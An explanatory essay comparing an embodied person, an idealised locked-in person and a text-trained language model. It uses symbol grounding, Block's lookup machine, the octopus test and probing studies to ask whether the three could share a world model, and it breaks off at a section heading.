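# Can a model trained on text share a world model with a person who learned through the senses?

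## The three cases and the argument built on them

A world model is an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is laid out or how it changes. A person, an animal or a machine can use one to predict things or answer questions. Someone who knows a city well, for example, has a world model of its streets and can use it to plan a detour. People build most of their world models by seeing, hearing, touching and moving about, and they add to them by talking and reading. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can get whatever world model it has from writing alone. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program could form the same world model as a person, and whether its words would then mean what the person's words mean.

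One way to understand the disagreement is to compare an embodied person, a locked-in person and a language model, assuming that a reader who sees only their text cannot tell them apart. The embodied person is an ordinary adult with working senses and limbs. The locked-in person grew up the same way, then lost all sensation and movement, and now exchanges only text with the world. The language model also exchanges only text, but it learned from written text, without images, sound or action.

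| | Embodied person | Locked-in person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sensory experience | Yes | Yes, until the loss | None |
| Present sensory input | Yes | None beyond incoming text | None beyond incoming text |
| Imagery | Usually | Usually, from memory | Presumably none |
| Power to act | Whole body | Only by writing | Only by writing |
| Text exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "presumably" in the last column marks an assumption. A Big Think article on text-only models says it is safe to assume that they never think in pictures, because they have never seen anything.

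The three-way comparison seems to have no canonical published source, though people have long discussed its cases separately. The nearest thing to it is an informal exchange in a comment thread, *Summalecton 12*, on lukstafi's Substack. A commenter imagines a human who gained knowledge in the proper way and is now shut in a room with no further access to reality. The commenter says the human probably still has the knowledge, and asks whether a chatbot isn't in the same position. lukstafi replies that the outside world matters "diachronically", meaning through the past, because evolution shaped the human's cognitive architecture and learning during development shaped its contents. The commenter still objects to any notion of knowledge that depends on a system's history instead of its current properties.

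### How a text-trained model learns

A text-trained model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the procedure in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The text is cut into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives a position in a space with many dimensions. It then computes a probability for each possible next token from the vectors of the tokens so far. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its calculations) to make the right token more probable in that context and the others less.

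The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose the next word after "The dog buried its" is "bone". A model that gave "bone" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.6 on that word. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the error falls to about 0.9. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words.

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "dog" should lie nearer to "puppy" than to "invoice". Unlike the arbitrary symbols of older AI programs, these vectors carry information about how people use words, but the procedure that produces them uses only text, without any contact with actual dogs.

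Training on text alone is now something of an extreme case. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a 2026 blog post, which has the same title as their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that language models have become more multimodal since 2023, meaning that developers train them on images, sound or other signals as well as text. Developers also build them more often into systems that use tools, and rely more on fine-tuning, which is further training toward norms such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Some recent robot-control models learn from images, language and records of bodily movement together. A model trained only on text is still the right one for this comparison, because training on pictures or movement would blur the difference between learning from text and learning through the senses.

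### Real locked-in patients and the idealised one

Locked-in syndrome is a real condition, but it involves much less sensory loss than the thought experiment requires. It typically follows a brainstem stroke that leaves the cerebrum mostly unaffected, according to *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Patients with the classical form cannot speak or move their limbs, but they remain conscious and can move their eyes up and down. Those with the incomplete form keep some other voluntary movement, while those with the total form lose even the eye movements. The syndrome is rare. In 2021, a national registry in Norway, which has 5.5 million inhabitants, included 51 people who had lived with complete or incomplete locked-in syndrome for more than six weeks.

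Many patients communicate by blinking for yes and no, by picking out letters on a board with their gaze, or through a computer that tracks their eyes. The last two methods require sight. *Locked-in syndrome* (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024) lists hearing among the abilities that patients keep. Touch usually survives as well, according to *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* (Bonin, Delsemme and colleagues, 2022). Of the 51 patients surveyed, 25 had felt pain in the previous two weeks. Only 17% of the people contacted ended up in the analysis, so the true rate is uncertain, but the survey leaves little doubt that many locked-in people feel their bodies. Not all feel them fully, since *Locked-In Syndrome*, a systematic review of long-term management, lists sensory loss among the features of the condition.

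The thought experiment also idealises by assuming that thinking is intact. Voity and colleagues report that many patients recover reading, visual recognition and short-term memory, but many have lasting trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic and problem solving.

Some patients come closer to the idealised case. Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, worked with four people who could no longer use eye trackers because motor neurone disease had nearly abolished their eye movements. The four learned to form complete sentences with a system that works through sound and picks up the faint electrical signal of the remaining eye movement. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, worked with a patient even closer to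 the idealised case, who spelled using signals recorded inside the brain. Even these people received sound. Outside fiction, words can reach a person only through a sense organ, so a human being who takes in nothing but text exists only in the thought experiment.

It also matters when the loss happens. Unless otherwise stated, the locked-in person here lost sensation and movement as an adult, after decades of seeing, handling and talking. A person cut off since birth would have no remembered colours or sounds and, if text somehow got through, would have to learn language from it alone, much as the model does. Even then the two would not match exactly, because evolution has equipped the human brain for a world of objects and other people before any learning starts. David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, holds that a thinker with no senses could in principle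 still have conscious thought of a limited kind, though no actual person has been in that position. Helen Keller, the American writer whom Big Think compares with text-only models, falls somewhere between the adult who becomes locked in and the person cut off since birth. She lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months but kept her other senses.

### The argument in six premises

Together, the three cases form an argument that a text-trained model's representations mean the same things as a person's. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the person or machine uses to produce behaviour.

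1. The embodied person's representations have meaning.
2. Losing the senses and the power to move does not remove that meaning, so the locked-in person's representations still have it.
3. The language model's text outputs equal the locked-in person's.
4. Equal outputs show that the two have the same world model.
5. What then separates the two is how the model was acquired and whether experience accompanied it.
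6. Neither of these differences changes what a representation means.

Therefore the language model's representations mean the same as the locked-in person's.

Few people would contest the first premise, and the second is nearly as secure for someone who becomes locked in as an adult. A sailor who has a stroke can still think about the sea. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) raises the question of whether communicating with a locked-in patient through a brain scanner is an "encounter", given that the patient does not physically interact with the world they share with the clinician, and treats it as an edge case. But that doubt is about the relation between patient and clinician, not about the sailor's memories. The second premise does not apply to a person cut off since birth, who had no earlier, sense-based meaning to preserve, so an argument about that person would need a different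 starting point.

The third premise is a stipulation, so nobody can refute it, but it is harder to state than it looks. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to define a machine that answers any written input as well as a human would, but some questions can be answered by only one person, such as what is in Tom Cruise's pocket. The essay settles for a machine that does better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English. That standard is too weak here, because the comparison requires the same text, not just text of the same quality. Stipulating the same text also doesn't make it equally true, as autobiographical questions show. If the locked-in person and the model are both asked what their childhood kitchen smelled of, and both answer "burnt coffee", the person is reporting a memory, while the model never had a kitchen.

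The serious disputes begin with the fourth premise. Its best-known opponent is the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar point about language models with an imagined octopus that learns to answer telegraph messages from their statistical patterns. *Verbal parity* defends text-only systems against Searle by arguing that the room as a whole would understand Chinese if it produced its answers using an internal model of how things in the world relate to one another. Equally good answers don't guarantee that it has such a model, though the essay adds that it is hard to imagine a system answering complex questions well without one.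 This seems a fair point, but it only supports the claim that the system has some world model, and premise 4 requires the system to have the same one as the person.

A critic could object that the fifth premise is incomplete. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) stresses that people, unlike language models, learn language from other speakers while doing things together in a shared world. The premise covers this difference, since it concerns how the two acquired language. It less clearly covers the locked-in person's imagery, which remains and may still play a part in their thinking. If the person answers a question about the shape of a bicycle by picturing one, and the model answers it some other way, then they differ in how they work now as well as in their pasts. A defender of the argument has to reply either that this is only a difference in experience or that it does not count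 toward the world model.

Premise 6 makes one claim about history and another about experience, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other. Those who think that only seeing can supply part of the meaning of a word like "red" will reject the claim about experience. The commenter and lukstafi were arguing over the claim about history. The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), shows that rejecting that claim need not count against language models. It argues that an internal state is about something in the world only if it stands in the right informational relation to that thing and has the right history of selection. On this view, history matters to meaning and premise 6 is false as it stands, but the paper also concludes that models trained on text alone can have a suitable history. It doesn't follow that their representations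 mean the *same* as ours, and in their blog post Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents are partly or wholly alien.

The argument can also be used in reverse. Someone who is certain that the conclusion is false but accepts the first five premises must reject the sixth, and so must hold that two systems with the same world model can differ in meaning because of their pasts or their experience. The comparison is therefore useful even to people who are not persuaded by the argument, because they have to say which difference between the person and the machine they are relying on.

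### The symbol grounding problem

Many who reject premise 6 do so because they think words need an anchor outside language. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of this idea in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shape. We can interpret the symbols as standing for things, but then the meaning comes from us, as it does with the words in a printed book. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

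Harnad illustrates this with two versions of learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the first, someone has to learn it as a second language with nothing but the dictionary. Looking up one string of unknown characters only leads to another, never to what any of them mean. Harnad calls this version difficult but not hopeless, because people do decipher ancient scripts and secret codes. He thinks they can do this because they already have a first language and experience of the world to match against the symbols. In the second version, someone has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thinks this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position.

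The locked-in person, given the dictionary, would face the difficult version, while the text-trained model faces something like the impossible one. The fit is good but not perfect. A dictionary contains only definitions, while a training corpus also contains recipes, court records, novels and arguments, from which a learner can extract far more about how words go together. Language models also compute with vectors, not the rule-governed symbols Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this second difference does not help by itself, because moving from one list of numbers to another is no better than moving from one symbol to another. They call the updated difficulty the vector grounding problem.

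Harnad's own solution is to ground words in the senses. A person who deals with horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and learns to pick out the features that tell a horse from a donkey. The name "horse" attaches to that learned detector. Once a person has grounded some names this way, they can learn other words from descriptions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to study how large this starting vocabulary has to be. If a reader already knows enough of the defining words by other means, the regress stops and the reader can learn the remaining words from definitions. On this account, the locked-in person can keep learning new words from text for years, such as the name of an animal discovered after the stroke, because they already have a vocabulary grounded in the senses. The text-trained model, on the same account,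 has no such vocabulary and can't get one from a larger dictionary.

Harnad (2024) keeps to this view in *Language Writ Large*. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. T2 covers verbal ability alone. T3 adds the ability to deal with objects as a person does, with the words tied to that ability. He says ChatGPT performs astonishingly well on the verbal side but lacks the direct sensorimotor connection between words and things.

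The locked-in person is a difficult case for this pair of tests. Such a person would fail T3 today because they can't pick up a cup or point at a cat, but nobody would conclude that their word "cat" had lost its meaning. So what the person can do now cannot be all that gives the word its meaning. Harnad's 1990 account can answer this, because it ties representations to objects through internal changes left by a history of dealing with them, and those changes could outlast the paralysis. But this answer makes meaning depend on the person's past, so it works only if the historical half of premise 6 is false.

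*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes Harnad's pessimistic view, that text-only models fail the symbol grounding problem, as the most commonly accepted one. It also reports that opposition has grown as researchers have found structured representations inside language models. The description is the paper's own reading of the literature, not a survey.

### Five meanings of "grounding"

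Part of the trouble is that "grounding" has several meanings. All of them concern a connection between a representation and something else, but the something else varies. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it picks out, as "Paris" picks out the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations in the same system, as when "football" calls up the feel of kicking and the look of a pitch.
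- Relational grounding connects it to other words or concepts, as "bachelor" is tied to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other, for instance when one asks the other to rephrase an ambiguous remark.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, as when the 1970s medical program MYCIN matched a patient's symptoms against its stored rules about blood infections.

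The embodied person has all five kinds of grounding. The locked-in person keeps sensorimotor grounding through memory and can still manage the communicative kind, slowly, by text. A text-trained model plainly has relational grounding, since its training captures relations among words. It arguably has epistemic grounding too, since one can get many facts out of it. It lacks sensorimotor grounding by definition. A chatbot can ask a user to clarify a question, but how far this counts as establishing common ground depends on whether one thinks the chatbot tracks what the user intends.

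Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the remaining kind, referential grounding, as the one the grounding problem is really about. They object that Harnad's sensory solution connects one representation to another. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a football helps only if the image is already about footballs, and that needs explaining for the image just as it does for the word. The same question applies to the locked-in person's memories as much as to anything in a machine. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only referential grounding, of the five kinds, connects to things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

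## When two world models count as the same

Premise 4 is that if the language model's outputs are the same as the locked-in person's, the two have the same world model. Whether this is true depends on how much text has to match and on what makes two world models the same.

Suppose a tourist asks two people the way from the station to the cathedral. One grew up in the city, and the other arrived yesterday and memorised a single set of directions. They give identical answers, but when the tourist adds that police have closed the bridge, only the resident can suggest another route. Equal answers in one conversation are therefore weak evidence that the same kind of knowledge produced them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes how a simple program could keep a conversation going. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, about 200 lines long, played a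 psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Equal answers to every possible prompt would be much stronger evidence. Let p(y | x) be the probability that someone who receives the text x replies with the text y, where x includes the whole conversation so far. A match in a single conversation only requires the person and the model to give the same y to the same x once, while full equality requires p(y | x) to be the same for both for every x and y. Nobody could check this, because there are too many possible prompts, but we can stipulate it in a thought experiment. Premise 4 is unlikely to be true without it, so from here on "equal outputs" means equal in this full sense.

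### Block's lookup machine

Even if two systems behave identically, they may work differently inside. Block illustrates this with an imaginary machine. A large team of programmers goes through every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and records on tape all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further sentence from the questioner, the machine finds the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far and types the next sentence from one of them. It can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types within the hour. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

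Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever one hears or reads, but his machine also counts against premise 4. He allows that the programmers could write Aunt Bertha's lines from a full psychological theory of her, and they could do the same for the locked-in person. The machine would then match the person's text for every prompt that fits into the time limit. Yet it would contain nothing that corresponds to the bridge, only a vast number of separate strings containing the word "bridge". Equal outputs therefore don't logically guarantee that two systems have the same world model, or that both have one.

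An obvious objection is that no such machine could exist, and Block does the arithmetic himself. The psychologist George Miller and his co-authors estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also suggests ways to save space, such as storing the conversations as a branching tree so that strings with the same opening share it, but he admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

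A defender of premise 4 can restate it as a claim about machines that could be built, rather than about concepts. Such a machine has too little memory to store an answer to every prompt, so if it answers them all as the person would, it has to work the answers out from something far smaller that many answers share. A language model with a trillion parameters, for example, can't store anywhere near 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

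This rules out the lookup machine, but it shows only that the language model must contain some compact structure, which could still differ from the person's. Block, for example, imagines Martians who behave just like us, and whose psychologists discover that their minds work on quite different engineering principles. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. But if he is right that such different processing can produce the same behaviour, then the same behaviour doesn't prove the same processing. He also imagines a computer that produces your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It needs no giant table, and it would contain a model of you, but it is much less clear whether it would also have your model of the city or only a model of someone who has one.

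### The octopus test

Block and Searle both allow that a system without understanding could give all the right replies. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that a learner with only text could do so. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and these intents are about things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form, the observable marks or sounds, cannot learn this relation.

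Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus recalls that B often praised A's messages about ropes and nails, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer and would give itself away.

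This is an objection to premise 3, not premise 4. It can't refute a stipulation, but if it is correct, no real model could fill the third place in the comparison. On the broader question, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reports that about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that some text-only models could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

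Some of what the octopus can't do is irrelevant to whether its text would match. Bender and Koller point out that it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, or build the catapult even if it had somewhere to build it. But picking out an object isn't writing, and the locked-in person can't build a catapult either, so only the written advice matters here. Whether a learner can learn to write good advice from text alone is partly an empirical question. Bender and Koller gave the bear example to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" The computer scientist Jacob Andreas describes a similar failure from 2020 in his talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024). In a story, Penny says not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, but GPT-3 continued with "He will get a top" and had Janet buy it anyway. By the time of the talk,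 newer models got this story right, though Andreas added that similar mistakes were still easy to provoke. These early failures therefore did not mark a fixed limit, but developers train many newer systems on more than text, so their successes are imperfect evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

Andreas also explains why text might be enough to keep the replies sensible. Writers describe situations that change according to rules, and many of these rules belong to physics or social life, not to language. He thinks a good way to predict text, and maybe the only reliable one, is to work out which situations the text so far could be describing, run them forward, and predict how someone would describe the result. In one of his examples, written instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids never include emptying a beaker that is already empty, so a predictor that tracks what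 is in each beaker will do better than one that only tracks which words tend to go together. An octopus with enough telegraph traffic would benefit in the same way from tracking A's ropes and coconuts.

Bender and Koller argue that more text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and an octopus that never learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But they assume that the only alternative to grasping meaning is something like Block's machine, and an octopus that tracks the contents of beakers isn't memorising pairs. The same problem affects their example of a model that has to run a program after reading all the Java code on GitHub but never seeing what programs do. They concede that public code contains unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, and that these count as partial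 grounding for a learner built to recognise them. Ordinary writing has plenty of rough equivalents, such as repair manuals that describe what happens when you turn a valve.

On balance, the octopus test doesn't establish that a text-trained model's outputs must eventually diverge from a person's. Bender and Koller are still right that the octopus has never had anything to do with a coconut. That matters for what its words refer to, and it would still matter if the octopus wrote excellent advice about catapults.

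### Models, lists of facts and shortcuts

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, so we need a more exact definition to say whether two world models are the same. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that it is used for predictive models of how things change, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

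For the comparison of the three cases, a system has a world model of some domain if it meets these conditions:

- Its internal states correspond to situations in the domain.
- The relations among those states match relations in the domain, such as what is next to what, or what follows when something happens.
- The system uses the states and relations to predict or to answer.

To define the matching of change exactly, let f map each internal state to the situation it corresponds to. Suppose the system is in state m, learns that event e has happened, and moves to state m′. The model is accurate in this case if f(m′) is the situation that results when e happens in f(m). For example, if m corresponds to a full beaker and e is someone emptying it, m′ should correspond to an empty beaker. If the domain involves chance, the model has to match the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The model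 doesn't have to cover everything. A good model of a city's streets, for instance, may include nothing about its drains.

A list of facts can give the same answers as a world model without being one. Take a town with ten junctions and fifteen streets. A complete list of directions needs an entry for every start and destination, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 entries. A map needs only the fifteen streets. Both work equally well for finding a route until something changes. If a street closes, deleting it from the map corrects every route that anyone then works out from the map. With the list, someone has to find and rewrite each entry that used the street.

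A bundle of shortcuts is harder to tell apart from a world model, because shortcuts generalise a little. A shortcut is a rule that uses a surface feature to reach the right answer without representing what makes that answer right. Mitchell describes a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. In its training photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its play collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. With enough shortcuts, a system could pass almost any particular test. But it would have no single place where one change to the represented situation carries through to all the answers that depend on it, as the deletion from the map does.

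World models also vary in which questions they can answer. Mitchell describes a range that Andreas proposed, with the solar system as the example. The weakest is a lookup table, which is hardly a model at all. A printed map of the solar system lets you find the planet nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, lets you find both. You need a simulator that includes gravity to find out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Two systems could have equivalent maps of a domain while only one had a simulator, so any claim that they share a world model should specify the domain and the range of questions.

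### A theorem about agents with goals

A theorem seems at first to support premise 4. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and that someone else could recover this model from the agent's choices. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

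The proof assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random.
- Someone can set the agent goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.
- On each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

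The recovered probability then differs from the true one by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This bound is smaller for better agents and longer goals.

The method recovers a probability from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 35% of pushes. The agent can use its first action to choose between two goals for the next twenty pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal. With k = 6 it picks "more than 6", which has a probability of about 58%, and with k = 7 it picks "at most 7", at about 60%. The choice switches at 7, so the estimated probability is 7/20, or 0.35. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the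 method on agents in a random environment with twenty states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error.

None of this applies directly to a program that predicts text. Nobody gives such a program goals in the world. Its training rewards it for predicting the next token, and Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate results need not contain a world model. The theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. If the state is the text so far, this assumption fails, because the text only gets longer. Nor does the program have access to the complete state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents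 that choose at random and observe only part of their environment, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in this extension still concern the real state of the environment. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concern only its observations can do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world. This exception covers a text predictor, because its score depends only on text. A language model trained to carry out long tasks on a computer comes closer to meeting the assumptions, although the recovered world model would be a model of that computer and its files.

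Even for agents that meet the assumptions, the theorem is weaker than premise 4. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would work just as well on an enormous table that listed a good action for every history and every goal. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. However, the method must produce the same result for two agents that always choose alike. In that sense equal behaviour does guarantee the same world model, but Block's machine could also have that world model in the same sense.

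### Three grades of sameness

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through several conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state might have to carry information about the world, share a structure with what it represents, or play a part in causing behaviour. These can also serve as standards for comparing two systems:

- Same information: whatever someone can decode about the domain from one system, they can decode from the other.
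- Same geometry: things whose representations lie close together in one system also lie close together in the other, and likewise for things far apart.
- Same use: corresponding states do the same work, so that changing one of them changes behaviour in a corresponding way.

Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small separate program trained to read a fact from a system's internal states. The probe has to be simple, or it may compute the answer itself, so Andreas used a linear one. Its success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. In his beaker experiment, the probe recovered the full state of about 75% of the objects, but assuming that nothing ever changes already gets 63% right.

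A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might recover the past moves in a board game from a model's internal states, then reconstruct the board using rules the probe itself had learned, even if the model never represented the board. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can intervene on its internal states. In their simplified example, one number inside the model is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. The researcher changes the number and checks whether the model's next move suits the altered board. If it does, the model was using that number to keep track of the square.

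Same use doesn't always require same geometry. The London Underground map distorts distances badly, yet a traveller who plans with it will change trains at the same stations as one who plans with an accurate map. For most purposes, though, same use is the most demanding of the three, and it is the one premise 4 requires. Information that only an outside observer could extract doesn't help produce behaviour, so it isn't a representation in the argument's sense.

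### Why geometry can leave the subject open

Same geometry is appealing because it compares distances within each system, so the systems don't need to share labels or store information in the same way. But even a close match may not show which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. The table gives invented distances between four colours in a person and in a model. The last column deliberately mismatches the ​person's colours with the model's, swapping red with blue and orange with green.

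| Person's pair | Person | Model, colours paired by name | Model, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red–green | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| red–blue | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| orange–green | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| orange–blue | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| green–blue | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with the person | | 0.98 | 0.93 |

If two lists of numbers have a correlation of 1, plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. A correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. The calculation subtracts each list's average from its entries, multiplies the results pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides by a number that measures how spread out the two lists are. The correlation is 18.67/19.08, or about 0.98, with the colours paired by name, and 17.67/19.08, or about 0.93, with the colours reversed.

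The reversed pairing scores so well because these colours lie almost in a row, from red through orange and green to blue, and a row looks much the same from either end. Suppose a researcher had only the two sets of distances, without the colour names, and tried all 24 ways of pairing the four colours in one set with the four in the other. The right pairing would score only slightly higher than the reversed one, and the next best would reach about 0.82. If the model's red–orange distance were 2 instead of 1, the right and reversed pairings would tie, and a real measurement could easily be off by that much. The researcher could then no longer tell from the distances whether a certain state in the model represents red or blue. The distances also don't show that they are about colour, since four villages along a winding road might be the same distances apart.

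The state becomes active when the word "red" appears in the text, which connects it to the word. This doesn't show that the state represents the colour, because part of the dispute is whether the word, as the model uses it, refers to the colour.

The mathematician Max Newman found a more radical form of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are in themselves. Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. For example, a simple structure might link one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to a fourth. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, any four things have this structure, even a teacup, a comet, the Eiffel Tower and Napoleon. We can number them and define a relation that holds only between the pairs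 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. So if we are told only that some things have a certain structure under some relation or other, we learn only how many things there are. Russell accepted the objection. For world models, it means that a structural match is far too easy to find if we put no limit on the relations. With a suitable choice of relation, the model's four colour states would match these four things perfectly.

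The natural reply is to count only relations that make a real difference, such as similarity, distance or causation. This excludes the teacup and the comet, since no such relation links them in the required pattern. The restriction is reasonable, but in adopting it we accept part of Newman's point, because we have to specify which relations matter and can't work that out from structure alone.

Once the relations are fixed, richer and less symmetrical structures allow fewer mappings. Four colours have six distances between them, while ten have 45. Ten things can be paired with ten others in more than 3.6 million ways, but if the 45 distances are irregular, only one pairing may preserve them all. Colours are also connected to things other than colours. Someone who swaps red with blue must also swap blood and embers with the sky and the sea, which soon breaks other links, such as the one between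 embers and heat. A large structure can still allow many mappings if it is regular. For example, a thousand points spaced evenly around a circle can be rotated or flipped onto themselves in two thousand ways.

Language seems to be irregular enough for this to work at least between languages. Bender and Koller mention translation systems that learned from separate texts in two languages, without translated sentences. They admit that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their claim that meaning can't come from form. They would then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Either way, the systems match words with words. A model's states could also have a single best match with the world, but one could still ask why that match should make them *about* the world. If two towns were built to the same irregular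 plan, a map someone drew of one would match the other equally well without being a map of it.

### How the three cases compare

Premise 4 holds up well if two world models count as the same when they contain the same information. If the model and the locked-in person reply alike to every prompt, a questioner can learn the same things about the world from either. The embodied person shares the knowledge that the locked-in person had before the loss, though their knowledge will diverge as the embodied person sees things that the locked-in person only reads about. Matching replies can't cover knowledge that people can't put into words, such as an exact shade of green or how to balance on a bicycle.

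The two people should have similar geometries, because the locked-in person learned colours with working eyes, though years without sight might blur them. Equal outputs don't establish that the model's geometry is similar too. If a questioner asks how alike red and orange are on a scale from 0 to 10, the model has to give the person's rating, but Block's machine would give that rating with no distances inside it. Researchers have to measure whether the distances inside real text-trained models resemble ours, as they have done with the models' colour judgements.

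Requiring the same use creates a difficulty even between the two people. The embodied person's representation of red helps them pick out a ripe tomato, but the locked-in person's no longer does. Harnad's T3, the test that includes dealing with objects, has the same problem with paralysed people. Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities offers a way around it. Paralysed people may not be disposed to do something, but they keep the capacity if they would do it given working organs. If the locked-in person regained sight and movement, they would reach for the red tomato. By that standard the two people still use "red" in the same way, but the text-trained model doesn't. If someone attached a camera to it, the rest of the system couldn't use the signals until further training had connected them with the word.

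A defender of premise 4 can reply that sorting tomatoes is a separate skill, and that a world model includes only the role a representation plays in inference. On that view, all three could have the same use, as long as the model's internal states play the same role in producing its answers as the person's do. Equal outputs make this more likely, but only examining the internal states could confirm it. Critics who think the ability to recognise red is part of representing it will reject premise 4 even if the inferences match perfectly.

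## What text-trained models represent, and whether sensory training leads to the same place

Researchers can examine a language model's internal states far more closely than a locked-in person's. They can record every number the model computes to produce its next token, change some of those numbers and run the model again. Many of the clearest results come from small models trained on artificial "texts", such as lists of moves in a game, because researchers know exactly what a correct world model of the game must contain.

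### A game board inside a move predictor

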